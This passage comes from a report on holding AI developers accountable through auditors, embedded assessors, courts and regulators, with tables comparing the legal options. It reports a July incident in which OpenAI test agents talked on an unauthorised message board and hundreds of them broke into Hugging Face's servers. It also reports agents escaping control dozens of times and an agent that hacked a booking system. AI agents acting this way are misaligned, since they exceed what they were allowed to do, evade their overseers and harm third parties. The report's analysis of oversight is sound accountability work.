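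| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less than at AAL-2 | The same with more confidence, though without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range, checked more directly | As little as possible | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every test in which its models try to hack something. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the monitoring policy and some logs, and would have to trust that the company had supplied logs for every test. At AAL-2, the auditor might also question the engineers and compare the logs with records of computer use, which would probably expose a test that somebody had forgotten to monitor. A company determined to hide a test could falsify those records too, and only an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule that out.

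Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research illustrates how much such an auditor depends on the company. According to that review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic wrote all of this evidence, though it went well beyond what the public had.

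Even AAL-1 requires something definite to check, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that auditors have it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. AI auditors often have to decide what a good result would look like, whereas financial auditors can apply accounting rules that took generations to develop. Cotra thinks that nobody will develop proper safety standards while the evidence stays hidden.

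Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove them wrong. It has since agreed to test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control. The auditor then has a definite claim to test, but may not have a reliable way to test it.

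### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since the main model involved was never going to reach a release test.

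In September, Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on 15 October, six people from METR with company equipment, desks and internal tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator too.

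METR staff had been working at Anthropic since August. By the end of October they had held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

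The auditors' access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not have seen. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

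METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had let METR examine the company's private evidence and publish its disagreement on this important point, which few developers had ever allowed an outside body to do.

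Readers still can't check who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). That is a respectable reason, particularly for people who think AI development is already moving too fast. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. This weakens the case for confidential audits, because other experts might have read the evidence differently.

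OpenAI announced its scheme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for bad behaviour that the company's monitors missed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to detect faults such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

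The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September it had already said it wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such delays are normal for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers, but they are harder to justify for a finding about poor management.

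Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in some detail, and they are tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
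| Publication | METR decides, with no company veto | Two public reports | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
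| What the assessor may say about gaps | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Critics told NPR that this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Von Arx complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the scheme may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

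Two of the restrictions would have mattered in July. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, and most of the activity in the break-in came from such a model. The public would have to rely on the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which will get Transluce's findings unredacted. Under the other restriction, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or the assessors can establish it independently, although it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm it. An employee who had watched managers miss a warning sign might well keep quiet because of these rules.

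An auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but unpaid work by non-profits will hardly be enough for a whole industry. Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture as another embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

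### Who would check the auditors

A developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a non-profit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would have the final say over the new body's standards. The body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be rigorous even at the risk of losing a client. A separate accreditation programme would certify auditors by tier and speciality.

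This was a recommendation in January 2026, and in September Anthropic wrote that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The closest thing to one is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. A developer that offers worse terms may be embarrassed by the comparison, but the standard can't stop an incompetent auditor from practising.

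Other reformers want the state to license the auditors and give their verdicts legal force. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a defence. Supporters now usually call such bodies independent verification organisations. Legal protection would give companies a much stronger reason to submit to an audit than a promise to the president does, but an injured person might lose in court because a private certifier had made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder rule, under which an audit would be evidence that a company took reasonable care and the court would decide how much weight to give it.

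Insurers could also demand audits. An insurer that has to pay for the harm a model causes wants to know how likely that harm is, and it could charge an unaudited developer more or refuse to cover it. It could do the same to a business that builds on an unaudited model, such as a hospital that uses an AI assistant to write to its patients. A bad audit would then cost a developer money even without a new regulator. However, no insurer could cover the largest losses.

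The market for this insurance was still small in January. Some insurers had responded to the uncertainty by excluding harm from AI, while the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist firm, had proposed a standard that took account of audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for those risks. They also want governments to require audits in their own contracts, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence. Requiring audits in contracts is probably the easiest of all these proposals to start with, because a government department can set conditions for its suppliers without waiting for an insurance market or a licensing system to develop.

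## Accountability through the courts

A court can order a developer to pay the people it has harmed, which no board or auditor can do. It can also make the company produce documents and its executives testify. A court can therefore meet every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, but only after somebody brings a claim that the law recognises.

### The case for liability

The most obvious purpose of a lawsuit is compensation. OpenAI's pause in training after the July incident cost the company money but did not compensate Hugging Face for the machines it had to rebuild.

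Lawsuits also bring out evidence. In discovery, the stage before an American trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. Judges can sometimes order disclosure even earlier. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge told the company to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The House members who requested OpenAI's logs of the July incident had no such order. However, much of the evidence from discovery stays confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public hears any of it.

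Internal documents matter because liability often depends on what a company knew. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) compares AI developers with the tobacco industry. The case against the tobacco companies depended less on how a cigarette worked than on proof that executives knew the danger and hid it. A jury can understand similar evidence about an AI developer without understanding machine learning.

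Courts can also deal with a harm that no legislator foresaw. Judges develop the common law case by case, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised it as "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles" to new situations. But a developer may learn what the law required only after losing a case.

The economic argument for liability is that developers who expect to pay for damage have a reason to look for dangers before releasing a model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI providers, as saying firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general" while Washington is deadlocked. Clarkson has a business interest in that view, but private lawyers don't need Congress's permission to sue.

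### Negligence and the Hand test

Negligence, in law, is the failure to take reasonable care. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused a kind of harm for which the law awards damages.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). If *B* is less than *P* × *L*, failing to take the precaution is negligent.

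Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on better containment for its tests, and without it there is a 2% chance that the developer's agents will do $5 billion of damage. If the containment would remove that risk completely, its expected benefit is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million. This is five times the cost, so the developer is negligent if it leaves the containment out. If the containment would only halve the risk, the benefit would be $50 million and the developer should still pay for it. The containment stops being worth the money when it lowers the probability of the damage by less than 0.4 percentage points.

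The 2% estimate is weak because nobody has a long record of escaped AI agents from which to calculate it. If the developer's expert witness persuaded the court that the true figure was 0.2%, the expected benefit would fall to $10 million and the same omission would be reasonable. In practice, American judges usually ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done rather than giving them a formula. Juries tend to look at what other companies do, and industry customs in AI are still forming.

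On the known facts, OpenAI would have trouble defending its conduct in July. It already had monitors that could have raised the alarm, so the burden of running them was probably small. It had set its agents to break into computers, so it was foreseeable that they might break into the wrong ones. There were also many warning signs. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, cites METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

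OpenAI could reply that it lowered the safeguards to learn what the models were capable of, and that this knowledge was valuable. That is a fair point about some of the safeguards, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. It is less convincing about the monitors, which need not have interfered with the test. OpenAI could also argue that an earlier alert would have changed nothing because its managers had already missed the meaning of earlier warnings, but a jury might not be sympathetic to that argument.

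A claimant wouldn't necessarily have to explain what went on inside the models. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court could likewise infer fault when an AI agent leaves a sealed test and enters a third party's servers.

The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because a gas leak emptied the neighbourhood. Hugging Face has a stronger case, because the agents entered its own machines, but OpenAI could argue that the agents did no physical damage. A court might also reduce any award to reflect the security flaws that the agents exploited.

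### Defective products and dangerous activities

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. American law imposes it mainly on sellers of defective products and on people who engage in abnormally dangerous activities.

In a product case, the claimant must show that a defect in the product injured her. The defect may be a manufacturing mistake, a dangerous design or the lack of a proper warning. Design defects are the important category for AI, and calling liability for them "strict" is somewhat misleading, because many states require proof that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. That requires comparing costs and risks, much as Hand did. California also lets a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

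Bystanders can sue over defective products, so Hugging Face would not need to have bought the models that attacked it. But product liability applies to companies that supply products commercially, and the main model involved in the July attack was unreleased. A claim would be more likely to succeed if a paying customer's agent had done the same thing.

Blasting with explosives is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts ask, among other things, whether serious danger remains even when everyone takes care, how common the activity is and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. Few companies set hundreds of agents to look for security flaws with the safeguards lowered, which favours strict liability. But OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such attacks far rarer. Because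 this finding suggests that precautions work, it helps someone who alleges negligence but weakens the argument that the activity stays dangerous however careful the developer is.

Negligence therefore fits the July incident best, although the first notable lawsuit over it used neither negligence nor product liability.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI and its Foundation in a California state court. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without permission, or to cause such access. LASST says that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, claiming that OpenAI's practices diverted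 LASST's work and resources to dealing with the hack. California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an advocacy group can sue under that law if it has spent staff time countering the practice it opposes. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The suit relies on a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its central rule: "it shall not be a defense... that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI has said that no human directed its agents' dangerous actions, but under this law the company cannot use that as a defense, even if it is true.

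The law doesn't itself make anyone liable, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person shares the blame. It also gives LASST little help with the hardest part of its case, which is proving knowledge. The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it. The messages that staff saw in May will matter a great deal, but staff could have seen agents reach the internet without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face.

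Federal hacking law raises a similar difficulty. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that an AI agent does not itself "access" a computer under that law. A person does, and Techdirt observes that the hard part is working out which person. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Neither the user, who wanted a place in the class, nor the developer, who had probably never heard of the gym, decided to hack anything.

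The rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work doesn't quite work for AI agents. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one unless the law first gives it duties to break. Until the law does that, claimants have to find fault in something the company's people did or failed to do.

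### Lawsuits over deaths and violence

The most advanced cases against AI companies concern chatbots and deaths. Some of the dead had never used the chatbot.

| Case | Allegation | Legal theory or main dispute | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | A Character.AI chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old boy's suicide | Defective design, among other claims | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
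| *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases joined to it, California state court | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or fed delusions | In *Raine*, strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition | Twelve cases coordinated in February 2026 |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg v. OpenAI, federal court in California | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | Wrongful death | Judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the case |
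| Widow of a Florida State University shooting victim v. OpenAI, federal court in Florida | ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack | Whether OpenAI could have known, had a duty to warn, or has a free speech defence | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026; the widow opposed it in October |
| Florida's attorney general v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | ChatGPT endangers the public | Product liability | Filed in June 2026 |

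The most important ruling so far came in the Character.AI case. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her son's death, and the defendants argued that the chatbot was not a product and that its words were protected speech. Both arguments have legal precedent. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide liable to two readers who were badly poisoned by mushrooms they had picked using the book, reasoning that product liability covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book.

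Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. Failing to check users' ages, for instance, is a design fault whatever the chatbot says. She also declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which includes statements from Garcia's side, celebrated the decision as recognition of a mother's right to take powerful companies to court. But it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. Because the case settled, no appeal court will review the ruling.

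The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so the family can still win if the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product. It also names Altman as a defendant. Similar suits followed, including one in November 2025 over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). A San Francisco court has since brought together twelve cases. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts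 and gave information about self-harm.

OpenAI has had less success with procedural objections. It argued that the Soelberg estate's federal case should not go ahead because the family was also suing in state court over the same deaths. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, finding that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). His decision did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

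Causation will be difficult to prove in all these cases because a person acted between the chatbot's words and the death. It is hardest to prove when that person attacked somebody else. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be harder to make about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Meyer cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account and that the company chose not to intervene, although alarmed employees urged it to. A company that looks for danger among its users may thus find it harder to plead ignorance than one that doesn't, so courts will have to be careful not to reward companies for failing to look.

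Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further than the private claimants. He opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and, in September, asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology.

### The Senate hearing and the argument over fault

On 30 September, the day after the LASST suit, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley called the agents products and said that if a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a hospital or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans were more worried about falling behind China. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews.

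Ohm, one of the witnesses, said that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices could already support civil cases. He was less confident about criminal law, because legislators wrote the hacking offences for humans and some require proof of intent. He therefore asked Congress to let consumers sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with a cyberattack by an AI agent.

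Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Social usefulness is one of the factors judges weigh for dangerous activities, and they will usually find a technology with more than a billion users useful. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies to improve testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

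Both could be right, because Calo's prediction is about judges and Ohm's proposal is for legislators. If Calo is right, anyone who wants strict liability has to get it from Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had already asked for legislation that specifies strict liability for AI development it regards as an "abnormally dangerous activity".

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when a developer has been careful. Suppose that the $20 million precaution reduces the chance of a $5 billion loss from 2% to 0.5%, and that no further precaution is worth its cost. The remaining risk has an expected cost of $25 million. Under negligence, the victims bear that cost because the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay bears the cost, and so has a reason to look for cheaper protection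 or reconsider whether the test is worth running. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a field where experts disagree.

Ohm's version covers only serious injury and death. The July incident caused neither, so Hugging Face would still have had to rely on Ohm's proposed right to sue or on existing law.

### Three bills in Congress

The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but it expressly rules out claims over negligently designed software. It therefore leaves out cases where a badly designed agent does the hacking and nobody intended it to. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the three bills that would make it easier to sue or prosecute.

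Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of the hearing (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the hacking law to make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable. Hawley had spoken of "reckless" design, but the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a standard for developers that is closer to negligence. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

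If the bill were applied to the events of July, it would remove the dispute over knowledge that complicates the LASST case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to. The dispute would instead be over whether the safeguards were reasonable. However, prison is a severe penalty for what amounts to carelessness, and a court would probably look closely at any such prosecution.

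Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the developers for damages. Third parties are those, like Hugging Face, that have no contract with the developer. The draft is open for comment before formal introduction, so its terms may well change.

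The AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley in 2025, is the broadest of the three. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and so settle the question that the Character.AI ruling left open for other courts. Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, set out who could sue:

- Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, or selling an unreasonably dangerous one.
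- They could sue a deployer, such as a hospital that uses an AI assistant, if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A deployer could also stand in for a developer that was insolvent or out of the court's reach, and then try to recover the money from the developer.
- Claimants would have four years from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

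Under the bill, a claimant in a design case would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that she could also argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define. Companies could not use contracts to waive these rights or unreasonably limit their liability. States could keep their own stronger protections.

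The bill defines developers to include companies that build systems for their own use, so it might cover an unreleased research model that ordinary product law would miss. But the list of who can sue names individuals and attorneys general, so a company in Hugging Face's position might have to persuade an attorney general to act for it. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects objections that applying the law retroactively is unfair and violates due process.

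### The European Union's new product liability rules

Europe has already made the choice that Congress is still debating, at least for products. A new product liability directive, which replaces a 1985 law, applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

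A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court may consider that an AI system keeps learning after it is sold. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

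The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and it must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions. In most cases it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. The defence could matter a good deal for AI models, whose abilities often surprise their developers.

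Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot could use these rules, but a business that lost its customer database could not.

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims that depend on fault. Its AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. If another firm's unreleased model attacked a European company's servers, the company would therefore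 have to prove fault under its own country's law, without the help the directive might have given.

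## Accountability through regulators and legislation

A court usually cannot act until someone has been harmed and sues, but a regulator can question a developer while a model is still in training. If the law allows, the regulator can punish a company that refuses to answer, whereas an auditor working under a contract can only complain or leave. A regulator can also protect interests that no single claimant owns, such as public safety.

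Officials with the power to demand answers from AI developers have already obtained some. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and sued it on 16 November. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's staff that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those incidents probably did not hurt anyone badly enough to justify a lawsuit, so private claimants would have had little chance of exposing them.

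### Six instruments, from lightest to heaviest

The table shows how six common regulatory instruments would apply to the July incident under a law that covered OpenAI's internal tests. Existing laws mostly do not cover them.

| Instrument | What it could have required before the break-in | What it could have required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | OpenAI publishes how it contains and monitors models during tests | OpenAI publishes what it has changed |
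| Incident report | OpenAI reports in May or June that agents have reached the internet without permission | OpenAI gives the regulator a full account within days |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can take the warning signs to the regulator without risking their jobs | Staff can tell investigators what the company's own report left out |
| Inspection | OpenAI shows inspectors whether its monitors are running | OpenAI hands over unredacted logs |
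| Fines | OpenAI pays for running tests without the monitoring it promised, even if no agent escapes | OpenAI pays for the breach and for any late or misleading report |
| Licensing | OpenAI gets permission before testing with reduced safeguards | OpenAI stops such tests until the regulator is satisfied |

The first three instruments depend on someone at the company understanding what they have seen. OpenAI's managers did not understand the signs they saw in May, so they might not have reported them even if a law had required it. Inspectors could have found the problem themselves, but only by looking in the right place at the right time. A licence would have given the state the most control, because OpenAI would have had to justify its safeguards before the test began. Neither the European Union nor any American state requires a licence to develop frontier AI.

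### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some unreleased models.

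Its main limitation is the definition of a catastrophe. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the threshold as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most kinds of reportable incident involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents arguably came close to that, but the state decided that the July hack fell below the threshold.

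An earlier bill, SB 1047, might have covered it. State senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, proposed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a critical failure of a developer's controls had increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener thinks the narrower law was a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

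The whistleblower rules are also narrow, protecting only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this to late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer who noticed the agents' messages in May while working on something else might not have been covered. California also protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but running a test without monitors is not clearly illegal.

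Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and tell directors about the concerns at least once a quarter. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes such channels as a way to get early warnings from the people closest to the technology. Employees could have used one to get the May warnings past the managers who did not understand them, although a quarterly update might easily have reached the board after the break-in.

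The first public allegations that a company broke SB 53 concern the duty to follow its own framework. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, says that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied, and pointed to assessments under an older internal framework. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

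If the Midas Project is right, the penalty would be modest. Only the attorney general can seek one, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since that leaves them fewer commitments to breach. OpenAI could have avoided this dispute by leaving tiers out of its framework.

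### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

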